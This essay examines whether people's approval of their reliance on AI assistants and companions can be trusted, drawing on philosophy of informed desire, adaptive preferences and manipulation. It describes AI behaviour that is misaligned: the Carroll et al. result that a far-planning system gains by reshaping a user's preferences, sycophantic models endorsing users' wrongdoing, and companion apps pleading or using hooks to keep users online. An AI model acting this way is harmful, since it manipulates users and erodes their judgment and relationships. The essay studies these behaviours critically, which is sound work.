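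In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals among her motives, even when they conflict with her other motives. If the man still wants to be a good brother, he has a reason to listen to someone who knows more about how to be one. But if he has given up that ideal too, his informed self is judging him by values he no longer holds, rather than correcting his mistakes. The criticism may be justified, but it isn't his own endorsement or rejection.

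#### What the knowledge might do to the adviser

Knowing everything might also change the adviser for the worse. Someone who learned every unkind thought his friends had ever had about him could lose interest in friendship. According to Gwern, Sobel suggests that an ideal adviser might go mad from the difficulty of the choices, or despise her actual self so much that she wished that self dead. Gwern dismisses this as anthropomorphism, arguing that what would break a human needn't trouble an ideal adviser. But the adviser has to remain enough like the actual person to speak for her, which limits how robust the adviser's defenders can make her.

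Railton tells A+ to imagine being in A's place, but admits in a note that A+ may not be able to set aside his own desires completely. He compares this to measuring people's preferences, which can change when people are asked about them, and concludes that we need to be careful about attributing interests to people. That caution is sensible, but it doesn't provide a way to separate what an adviser has learned from how learning it has changed him.

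One way to reduce the risk is to limit what the adviser may recommend. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that my informed self can't reasonably want me to want something if I have no rational way of coming to want it. Its advice is therefore limited by the information it could reliably convey to me. On this view, an adviser could not advise the man about the letters if its opinion of them depended on a kind of empathy he could never acquire, or on memories of a thousand lives.

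#### Whether full information is the right ideal

David Enoch asks why anyone should want the informed self's opinion. Gwern quotes his comparison with a watch. It makes sense to check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading made it noon, there would be no reason to want a better watch. Likewise, if informed desires make things good, rather than just helping people detect what is good, it seems arbitrary to prefer them to people's existing desires.

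This is a serious objection to Brandt's and Railton's accounts as theories of the good. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* draws the relevant distinction between theories on which a person's welfare consists in satisfying her preferences and theories that treat her preferences as evidence of her welfare. The objection is weaker against a test of endorsement, which doesn't need to explain what makes anything good. Most people already want to know if their choices rest on mistakes. The letter-writer wants to be close to his daughter, so he has his own reason to find out whether the messages are helping.

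### Advisers who disagree

People who accept that some informed version of themselves should decide still have to choose which version. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) discusses the view that what someone should value depends on what an idealised version of them would value. Carlsmith had been inclined to accept this view, but worries that it is circular, doesn't give definite answers, and makes people too passive.

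The letter-writer could consult several versions of himself. One has read a complete report on his family and his skills. Another has spent a year writing every letter by hand and come to enjoy it. A third has felt his brother's grief as his brother felt it. All three might be well informed and still give different advice. If he picks the one whose priorities seem most sensible, he is relying on the values that the adviser was meant to correct. Picking one at random would be no better, and asking a fourth version to choose would raise the same question about the fourth.

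Carlsmith concludes that a person can't keep trying forever to approximate the self he would become in ideal conditions. At some point he has to create himself, often in the here and now. If the man wonders whether he is "really" the kind of brother who writes his own letters, there may be no answer for a better-informed version of him to discover until he decides. He may become that kind of brother partly by writing the letters.

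This doesn't make the choice arbitrary. All the versions of him might agree that driving his daughter away is bad, in which case he doesn't need to choose between them. But when they disagree, a developer who favours one version can't claim to be just carrying out the man's wishes, because the developer has helped decide what those wishes are.

### A more modest test

A usable test should not require complete knowledge. It should rely on what seems to be the strongest part of Railton's argument, that people can often say how one or two new beliefs would change what they want. The test is whether a person would still want to rely on the AI in a particular way if she understood the facts most likely to change her mind, including what she is losing, how her reliance affects the people she cares about, what else she could do, and how the product encourages her to come back.

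To judge her own dependence, a person needs only the evidence available at the time, put in terms she can follow. Gwern reports that Loeb finds it implausible that what is good for a person depends on the science of her day. Relying on current science seems acceptable for a test of endorsement, though, provided that people look again when better evidence appears. The test should also require what Rosati, according to Norlin, calls "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person knows the available information and isn't in emotional distress. A woman whose companion app has just shut down may not be able to judge well whether she was right to use it.

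Her answer should also stay the same when she hears the facts in a different order or framed in another fair way. If she can safely go without the assistant for a few weeks, she may learn more from that than from a description of life without it. The facts should count against her reliance only because of things she cares about, or would come to care about through a process she could accept, since otherwise someone else, however well informed, is judging her life for her.

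Under this version, the programmer should know which of her skills are at risk. The woman with the companion should know how the company designs its messages and what happened to people in trials. Nobody has to calculate how happy she would have been in another life.

A man who has an assistant write his letters to his daughter should find out what she thinks of them. If she has stopped confiding in him and he wants her to start again, his fully informed self would clearly not endorse relying on the assistant. If she doesn't mind, but he still can't decide whether a letter he didn't write is really from him, no informed version of him has an answer he must accept. The assistant could reasonably keep helping him with the letters while he decides.

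## When the help changes what people want

The man with the letters can compare what he wanted from them with what he is getting. This is harder when the help has changed what a person wants. Suppose the woman with the AI companion downloaded it when she moved to a new city, hoping it would keep her company until she made friends. Three years later she has made none and doesn't want any. She now finds other people slow and touchy. She knows how the company designs its messages and what the trials found, and she approves of how she spends her evenings, though she would have been appalled by it when she downloaded the app.

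Giving either of them more facts may not make them agree. If the earlier woman's verdict always decides, nobody can legitimately outgrow an ambition, but if the later woman's verdict always decides, a product can pass the test by turning its users into people who approve of it.

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the story to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by unknowingly adjusting their wants to what they can get. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which someone deliberately trains herself to want what is available, as an injured runner might set out to enjoy swimming. He thinks adapting unknowingly undermines autonomy, but planning need not. As a rough test, he suggests that people who adapt unknowingly tend to think less of what they can't have, while people who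 plan tend to think more of what they can.

The woman seems to have adapted in the first way, since she has mostly come to think less of other people. In the fable, the fox may falsely believe that the grapes are sour, or his tastes may have changed so that even sweet grapes no longer appeal to him. If the woman believes that her old colleagues wouldn't want to hear from her, she might learn otherwise by calling them. If she has stopped enjoying company, she may have no false belief to correct, and the modest test from the last section won't help much.

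Her case is also worse than the fox's in one respect, because the companion she adapted to reduced her options. She spent evenings with it that she might have spent meeting people, whereas the grapes were out of the fox's reach before he changed his mind.

Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in India for years and accepted that men there earned more and could be promoted while she couldn't. Nussbaum concludes that people's satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a society treats them justly. She instead uses a list of capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or be, which includes forming attachments to other people. On this view, the woman's contentment wouldn't excuse the loss of her ability to make friends. But Nussbaum leaves people free not to use their capabilities, so a woman who could have friends and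 prefers her companion has lost nothing on the list.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and would probably change once she had better conditions and had thought about it. Khader doesn't assume that people with such preferences lack autonomy, and wants outsiders to work with them instead of deciding for them. Her last condition is useful because people can sometimes test it. The teenagers who used Character.AI less once they had friends or a partner seem to have wanted it partly because they had nothing better.

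Donald Bruckner thinks critics have condemned adaptive preferences too quickly. People come to love the food they grew up with and the careers they happened to enter, and nobody calls them irrational. He thinks the adaptive preferences worth pursuing are those a person endorses on reflection. He admits that this test needs more work, because someone could endorse contradictory preferences even after reflection, and requiring full information about every alternative would ask too much. *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) similarly argues that when adaptive preferences are bad, it is not because they are adaptive.

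This is very close to Anthropic's test and has the same weakness, since the woman's three years with the companion may have shaped her appraisal as much as her preference. It doesn't follow that her preference is defective. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, rejects Ben Colburn's argument that something is wrong with any preference people form through influences hidden from them. If Bruckner is right, her failure to notice the change doesn't discredit what she now wants, though the company may still have wronged her by causing the change.

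Perhaps there is no single answer to whether her new preference is good for her. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person when judged from one time in her life and unobjectionable when judged from another. Terlazzo draws on the possibility of experiences that transform people.

### Becoming someone else

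In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul imagines a person with one chance to become a vampire. Her friends have all done it. They tell her that it is wonderful, that they would never go back, and that she can't understand it until she tries. The change would teach her something she can't learn any other way, and it would alter what she cares about. Paul thinks having a first child is similar. Someone facing such a choice can't simply imagine each outcome and pick the one she would like best, because she doesn't know what one of them is like and what she likes depends on which she picks.

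The vampires are sincere and know what being a vampire is like, but the bite that taught them this also gave them a taste for blood. Enthusiastic reviews by longtime users of companion apps have the same weakness. Still, an app probably changes most people much less than parenthood does, and using ChatGPT for spreadsheets may not change someone in any way that matters here.

Paul suggests that people can choose rationally by asking whether they want to discover who they would become. This works badly for AI because hardly anyone chooses to be changed by it. The woman downloaded an app to get through the winter and never decided to become someone who prefers it to people.

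Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) treats a person's past, present and future selves like members of a group. Each self rates a possible life, and the life's overall value is a weighted average of the ratings. Pettigrew thinks a past self may deserve some weight if she made sacrifices for a project the present self would like to drop, but he doesn't give one correct set of weights for everybody.

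Suppose that a woman rates her life 5 out of 10 and would keep doing so if an AI left her alone. The AI could instead change her so that she later rates her life 8, although her present self rates that same life 3. If her present and later selves have equal weight, the changed life scores 5.5, which beats the 5 she has now. If her present self has weight *w*, the changed life scores 3*w* + 8(1 − *w*), which is more than 5 whenever *w* is below 0.6. Giving her present self half the weight therefore wouldn't protect her from a company that could change her in this way.

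If a person gives less weight to future selves who share few of her values, she could end up ignoring the one self who might help her. An alcoholic, for example, may share few values with the sober person he could become.

### Eight standards for a changing person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what an AI should aim at when it can change the person it serves. They extend the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which a system at each step observes the state of the world, acts, and collects a reward. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. In the usual model, the reward function, which scores each step, never changes.

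Carroll and colleagues add a "cognitive state", θ, which includes a person's preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else in her that affects how she evaluates what happens. An action can change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function. If no policy is best by all the reward functions she could come to have, somebody has to decide which of those functions count.

The paper compares eight ways of deciding. To apply them to the woman who rates her life 5, suppose that she rates it once a month for a year, and that the AI either leaves her alone or influences her throughout. If it influences her, she gives a 3 in the first month, because she still has her present values, and an 8 every month after that. Suppose also that her changed self would rate her old life 4.

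| Standard | Whose ratings count | Influence | Leave alone | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers in each month, as she is in that month | 3 + (11 × 8) = 91 | 12 × 5 = 60 | Influence |
| Final reward | Her self at the end, for the whole year | 12 × 8 = 96 | 60 | Influence |
| Initial reward | Her present self, for the whole year | 12 × 3 = 36 | 60 | Leave alone |
| Natural shifts reward | The self she would have been each month without the AI (here, her present self) | 36 | 60 | Leave alone |
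| Constrained real-time reward | As in real-time reward, but the AI may not alter how her values develop | Ruled out | 60 | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, for the next step only | 3 | 5 | Leave alone |
| Privileged reward | One self that somebody has picked as correct | 36 (present self) or 96 (changed self) | 60 or 48 | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every self she could become, each with a veto | Vetoed by her present self | Passes | Leave alone |

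Real-time reward tries to satisfy the person at every moment by her own standards at that moment. A system can therefore raise her ratings by improving her life or by changing how she rates it, and both count equally toward the total. Influence is ahead after two months, by 11 to 10. She objects to it only in the first month and, once changed, approves every month afterwards. Even if she rated the first month −100, influence would pull ahead in month 37.

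Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases in which a person can change once, irreversibly. If her average reward after the change would be sufficiently higher than the best she could get without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by changing her. In one of their examples, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. If the assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does, it will support her unhealthy eating, and she will end up truly satisfied.

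Final reward encourages influence even more, because it gives the earlier self's objection no weight. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, since people rate a response after reading it, and a response can get a higher rating by winning them over with flattery. They compare real-time reward to recommender systems that learn from clicks. These comparisons depend on simplifications, but they suggest why a developer could end up rewarding influence it never intended.

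The standards that leave this woman alone give bad results in other cases. Suppose a therapy chatbot aims at initial reward and its user, Charlie, starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them by himself. Aiming at initial reward doesn't always prevent influence either. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would be miserable.

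Judging by the self a person would have become without the AI allows for ordinary growth, but it excludes help that makes people better than they would otherwise have been, which is the purpose of a good teacher or therapist. The constrained standard is stricter still, and in most of the paper's examples it permits only doing nothing. A myopic system ignores the future, but it can still influence people when the reward is immediate. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now and loses the reader's trust later. The privileged standard works if somebody picks the right self to judge by. A fully informed self is one candidate, with all the problems that involves.

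The paper's own proposal, ParetoUD, allows only policies that every self the person could become thinks at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among those, it selects a policy that can't be made better for one self without making it worse for another. If the woman's present self had rated the changed life 6 instead of 3, both her selves would have preferred it, and ParetoUD would have allowed the influence. But giving every possible self a veto blocks a great deal. For example, if a man would hate sobriety while he was still drinking, that self could veto help his sober self would be grateful for.

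The numbers also don't show whether a change in what someone wants is desirable. A bored student might rate a life of mathematics 3 now and 8 after a year with a good tutor. Her case is mathematically the same as the woman's, yet most people would be pleased for her. Carroll and colleagues note that changing an example's story while keeping its mathematics can change whether the influence seems desirable. They also acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly evaluate a move from one reward function to another. The model therefore has no direct way to represent the student's wish that she liked mathematics, or the woman's wish, three years ago, not to become someone who had given up on people.

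Those wishes seem to separate the two cases. The student wanted the change before it happened and would presumably approve afterwards of how the tutor brought it about. If a person approves of the change itself both before and after it happens, there is little to object to on her behalf, however she would rate her old and new lives at either time. If she approves only afterwards, her approval is weaker evidence, but it still counts for something, because people do sometimes discover that they were wrong about what they wanted.

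### The pull of the present life

Even if a person's values stay the same, she may approve of her reliance on AI mainly because it is already part of her life. Psychologists call an irrational preference for how things already are status quo bias.

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in, and took this to show that they care about more than how their lives feel. Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario by telling students that their lives so far had been a simulation and asking whether they wanted to leave.

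According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% of participants chose reality over a simulated life when they were told nothing about their real lives. Only 13% did when told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and only 50% did when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still attributes the results to status quo bias and risk aversion.

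These groups had only 24 students each, according to Weijers (2018), *Experience Machine Experiments*, so the 13% was three people. A larger experiment found a more modest effect. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's own question to 79 students, and 66 preferred reality. Weijers then wrote a version about a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine, so that neither option was the status quo. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 55% favoured the machine in this version. Of the shift of about 40 percentage points, Weijers attributes only 12 to neutralising the status quo, another 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to removing other distractions.

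Attachment to people may explain part of what looks like bias. De Brigard's students would have had to leave behind everyone they knew. In a later survey by Weijers, 42% of 140 people thought they should accept a permanent place in a machine. Another 101 people were given a version in which their friends and family had all gone into machines of their own, and 68% thought they should accept. The woman with the companion may likewise refuse to give it up because she would miss it. That isn't a mistake in reasoning, although she may be wrong to think of the companion as someone.

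Attachment to the life people already have doesn't explain everything either. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, asked 81 people to choose for a stranger between a real life and an equally happy simulated one, and 73 chose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises the study for not letting people call the two lives equally good. That is fair, but people also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Many people seem to value reality, happiness and familiarity, and to weigh them against each other. Somebody who says she is happy with her AI assistant may be reporting any mixture of these.

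### Reversing the question

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's *The Reversal Test* (2006) offers a way to check for status quo bias. When someone thinks increasing a quantity would be bad, the test is to ask her whether reducing it would be bad too. If she says yes, she is claiming that the quantity is already at about the best level, and she needs to explain why. Otherwise, there is reason to suspect that she just prefers what she is used to. The EA Forum's *Reversal test* distinguishes this from De Brigard's method, which redescribes a proposed change as the status quo.

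The invented programmer might say that delegating more of her work would be bad because she would stop understanding the code, and that delegating less would be bad because she would miss her deadlines. That could be a good explanation if the assistant is reliable at routine code and poor at design, and she divides the work accordingly. But if she delegated half as much a year ago and that also seemed about right, she has some reason to wonder whether any amount would seem right once she got used to it.

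Her critics should take the test too. If they think more reliance on AI would be bad for people, they should say whether people should also rely less on calculators, search engines and satellite navigation. If not, they need to explain why people should stop at roughly the tools the critics grew up with. They may be able to, since a calculator, for example, doesn't flatter anyone and does the same thing for every user. But that is an objection to particular features of AI, and it wouldn't apply to an assistant without them.

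Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test, in which something pushes a person away from the status quo and then stops. Suppose the companion app shuts down for a year, and the woman gradually and unhappily starts to spend time with people again. Then the app comes back. If she wouldn't return to it, her refusal to give it up today probably has more to do with the pain of stopping than with how good the companion is.

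The same test works on a man who is proud of never having let an AI write his letters. He imagines that a stroke slows his writing, that he uses an assistant for a year, and that he then recovers completely. If he thinks he would keep using it, his present refusal may be mere habit, but if he thinks he would be relieved to write his own letters again, he seems to have a real objection. Neither answer is conclusive, because a year with the assistant might change what he thinks a letter is for, just as a year without the companion might change the woman.

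Bostrom and Ord accept that the difficulty or harm of changing can be a good reason to leave things alone. This limits what their test can show here, because dependence is reliance that is hard or harmful to end. A person might consistently wish she had never started and still prefer not to stop now. Asking whether she would endorse her dependence on reflection doesn't separate these two judgments. If she holds both, a developer has good reason not to cut her off suddenly, but no excuse for making her more dependent.

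### Reflecting with an AI's help

Many people would probably ask an AI to help them work through such questions. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu's *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018) proposes a system to give this kind of help. The user tells it her moral principles, and it gathers the relevant facts and advises her on how to act on them, with more information and consistency than she could manage alone. Giubilini and Savulescu think the advisor would respect her autonomy because the principles are hers.

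An advisor of this kind helps most when a person's values don't change. Yuxin Liu, Adam Moore, Jamie Webb and Shannon Vallor object in *Artificial Moral Advisors* (2022) that the proposal wrongly assumes each user has a fixed set of moral values. If the woman enters the values she holds after three years with her companion, the advisor will give her consistent, well-researched advice to carry on.

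Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), worry instead that such an advisor leaves its user too little to do. They prefer an assistant that mostly asks questions. It would press her to say what she means, point out where her views conflict, supply evidence, and leave the conclusion to her. This seems better for her ability to reason, and it gives her a chance to question the values she started with.

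But the assistant chooses the wording and order of its questions, and these can sway her just as the wording and order of facts can. Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels's *AI Moral Enhancement* (2023) suggests using several AI interlocutors, each trained in a different tradition of thought. That would make it harder for any one outlook to determine which questions she considers, though she could still spend all her time with the interlocutor she found most agreeable.

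Some evidence suggests that people underestimate how much AI advice influences them. Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl's *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023) reports an experiment in which people read advice from ChatGPT before deciding whether it was right to sacrifice one life to save five. ChatGPT had argued for both sides on different occasions, and people tended to follow whichever advice they saw, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most believed they would have given the same answer without the advice. The experiment tested a single piece of advice about strangers' dilemmas, so the effect on someone's view of her own life could be smaller, or larger if she has talked to the same system every night for years.

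By then the AI may also have helped shape the account of herself that she consults. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on how people interact with computers, notes that personalised systems can now produce material that users incorporate into their accounts of who they are. If the companion has told the woman for three years that she is a private person who finds others draining, she may repeat this as self-knowledge when she explains why she approves of how she spends her evenings.

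Endorsement reached with an AI's help can still count. People have always reflected with the help of friends, priests, therapists and novels, and a rule against help would disqualify many good decisions. But the woman's verdict shouldn't depend on one particular helper. If she reaches the same view with her sister, or with an assistant from a company that gains nothing if she stays, and still holds it a week later, there is no special reason to distrust it. A view she holds only while talking with her companion is weak evidence of what she thinks.

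An AI could also do something more modest and keep a record of what she wanted. When she first downloaded the app, it could have asked what she hoped to get from it and what would make her stop using it, then shown her those answers each year, word for word. They wouldn't bind her. She might read that she had meant to use the app only until she made friends, and conclude that she had been wrong about needing them. But she would have to disagree openly with her earlier view, instead of forgetting that she had ever wanted anything else.

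## Whether a helpful system can manipulate

The woman's approval of her evenings would count for less if her companion had manipulated her into it. But people who manipulate others usually do so intentionally, and the companion may have no intentions. It may also have done her some good. How much her approval counts therefore depends partly on whether a system without intentions can manipulate someone, and whether a benefit to her would excuse the manipulation.

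The main accounts of manipulation give different answers. Four invented cases show where they disagree:

- Flattery: A man who has quarrelled with his brother asks an assistant what to do. It gives him good reasons to apologise, and adds that he is a thoughtful person. He is, but the compliment is there because users like compliments.
- Reminder: A man asks an assistant to remind him every evening to take his pills, and to mention his granddaughter, because he knows that this will get him out of his chair.
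- Plea: A woman says goodnight to her AI companion. It replies that it needs her and begs her not to go.
- Framing: A programmer asks whether some code is safe to use. It is. The assistant says so, and adds that any competent engineer could see it at a glance, so she feels too foolish to check.

### Four accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The person must be unaware of the influence and unable to discover it easily. Once she knows about it, she can weigh it like any other consideration. On this account, influence can be manipulative even when it benefits the person. Suppose someone plans an evening of martinis, although she agrees that she shouldn't drink. If her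 friends secretly arrange for her to come across articles about the calories in alcohol, they manipulate her, even though she ends up doing what she thought best.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, borrowing an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and although she can clearly see what he is doing, she feels so guilty that she cancels.

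Susser and colleagues would reply that Janice's father persuaded her with bad reasons if she could have resisted, and coerced her if she couldn't. This seems strained, and it would also imply that the companion isn't manipulating the woman, since its plea is as open as the father's. They could say instead that the companion's plea is partly hidden, because the woman doesn't know that the app sends similar messages to thousands of people, or that such messages keep them online. But hardly anyone knows everything about why they receive a message, so Susser and colleagues would have to specify which facts she needs to know.

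Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) defines manipulation without requiring secrecy. Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, desires should be for things the person has reason to want, and emotions should fit the situation. Manipulating someone means pushing a lever away from its ideal setting. The companion's plea does this if it makes the woman feel guilty about hurting something she can't hurt.

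In Noggle's theory, the manipulator's own beliefs determine which settings are ideal. A system with no beliefs about ideals therefore can't manipulate anyone, although the people who build it can. Barnhill keeps most of the theory but replaces the manipulator's beliefs with what is actually in the person's interest, which allows for manipulation by software. Her version also comes closer to letting a benefit excuse the influence, because pushing someone towards what is good for them no longer counts as manipulation.

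Cass Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016) treats manipulation as a matter of degree. An effort to influence someone is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage her capacity for reflection. The word "effort" suggests intent, but the rest of the test concerns the effect on the person, and that part can apply to software. A benefit to her might justify the influence, but it wouldn't show that she had reflected. The test's weakness is that it doesn't specify how much reflection is sufficient, since a fire alarm engages very little and nobody objects to it.

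Klenk argues that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants a certain effect and doesn't care whether his method shows the other person the reasons she has. Janice's father may sincerely want her to be safe, but he goes on about his fear because it works, whether or not it tells her anything about New York. This account seems to fit AI systems best, because it doesn't require malice. But Klenk doubts that wholly unintended influence is manipulation, so there must still be an aim. The aim could belong to the company, or perhaps to a system that acts on its own to keep people engaged.

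| Account | Flattery | Reminder | Plea | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Only if he can't tell what the compliment is for | No | No, unless it is enough that she doesn't know its purpose | Yes, if she doesn't notice why she stopped checking |
| Push away from ideals | No, if he is no more pleased than he should be | No | Yes, if her guilt is misplaced | Yes, because her embarrassment is misplaced |
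| Too little reflection | Slightly | No, because he reflected when he set it up | Yes | Yes |
| Carelessness about reasons | Yes for the compliment, no for the advice | No | Yes | Yes |

These verdicts are for a person who behaved as the system does, and leave aside whether software can have the aims that the accounts require. The reminder isn't manipulative on any of the four accounts, even though it works on the man's feelings, because he chose it and knows how it works. But his request covers only what he understood. If the assistant started inventing stories about his granddaughter crying, he could fairly say he never asked for that. Similarly, a woman who signs up for a caring companion hasn't asked it to beg her to stay at midnight.

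The framing case shows why a benefit is a poor excuse for manipulation. The programmer has a true belief and safe code, but she would have accepted a wrong answer just as readily, as many people did in the puzzle experiments. Sometimes a benefit does justify manipulation, as when someone tricks a drunk friend out of his car keys.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

Micah Carroll and colleagues' *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) maps the possible definitions along four axes (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) without choosing between the accounts above. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman's *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) defines incentive and intent in ways that can apply to software. A system has an incentive to behave in some way if that increases its reward during training. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects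 some objective, even if it doesn't think as a human does.

A chatbot that produces one pitiful goodbye by chance has no intent in this sense, but one that works out which users will stay if it pleads, and pleads only with them, probably does. Covertness is a useful warning sign, though Franklin and colleagues accept that it sometimes misleads. Harm is even harder to use as a test. If manipulation had to leave someone worse off overall, the programmer with the safe code would have no grounds for complaint, and we would have to decide whether the woman's new life was worse than her old one before we could say whether the companion had manipulated her.

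Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* uses the term "laundry list" for definitions that combine such features. A list is useful for auditing a product, but it doesn't establish how many of the features are enough to count as manipulation.

If a system has no intentions of its own, someone else's may be enough for it to count as manipulative. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests considering the designers' or user's intentions, or the product's purpose. Another option is to ask which effects were foreseeable, as courts do in negligence cases.

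Intention matters a great deal when deciding whom to blame, or whom to punish under a legal ban, but much less when deciding whether to trust a person's endorsement. If pleading has worn down the woman's judgment about her evenings, her approval of them is equally unreliable whether a designer wrote the pleas or they emerged by accident. A system without intentions can therefore manipulate in the sense relevant to endorsement. Someone who reserves "manipulate" for deliberate acts can use another word here, but should still discount her approval.

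### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is the closest real equivalent to the flattery case, though the advice is often worse. *Science* published *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, in March 2026, with a third experiment added. The published version has 2,405 participants in all and reports that eleven models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

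For one comparison, the researchers took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every poster to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The Decoder quotes a similar case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top reply on Reddit said visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". The models also endorsed 47% of the actions described in 6,560 statements about things like lying, forging a signature or harming oneself.

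In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set either to affirm the person's actions or to disapprove of them.

After talking to the affirming chatbot, people in the third experiment rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger for imagined conflicts, at 43% to 62% for being in the right and 21% to 28% for willingness to repair the relationship. When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

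The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Without one, the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from the flattery and how much from the criticism. No one knows who was at fault in the live conversations, either. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, and the disapproving chatbot may have talked them into apologising. But the experiments do show that a short conversation can move people's view of their own conduct in whichever direction the chatbot leans.

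Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't significantly reduce its effect on their judgments. Whether the tone was warm or machine-like made no significant difference to those judgments either.

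Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This is close to hidden influence, because they could see that it agreed with them but apparently didn't realize it would have done so whether or not they were right. It also did little to make them reflect, since its replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A man who gets this kind of advice about his brother may think it is impartial, and be more confident in his own judgment than if he had asked nobody.

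### Pleas at the end of a conversation

Companion apps provide real examples of the plea. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp said goodbye 200 times to each of six popular apps, after four exchanges of ordinary chat, and classified the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one tactic they considered manipulative. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, used none.

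Another AI model simulated the users in this audit, so the figures describe the apps and not real people's conversations. The share of all conversations affected is probably smaller, because many people leave without saying goodbye. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, although longer conversations were more likely to have one.

The definition is also fairly broad. About a third of the replies counted as manipulative suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might say without anyone minding. It is harder to defend the roughly one-fifth that implied leaving would hurt the companion, or the 13.4% that described holding the user back or refusing to let them go.

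De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six scripted answers, and participants could leave or carry on. On average, they stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages after a plain goodbye. When Jessie said "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", they stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.93 messages. The most effective answer was a hook, in which Jessie said there was one more thing it wanted to say before they went. Participants who got this answer stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60 messages.

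The researchers summarise this as up to fourteen times more engagement, a figure that is large partly because hardly anyone answers a plain goodbye. The hook kept people in the conversation for less than an extra minute and a half. But a companion can use one every night, and the experiment doesn't show whether people would learn to ignore it.

Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In another experiment with 1,160 adults, people who got the hook and people who got a plain goodbye expected to enjoy continuing about equally (roughly 57 out of 100), but those who got the hook were more curious (68 against 51). When the answers were more forceful, some people stayed to argue and many others stayed to be polite.

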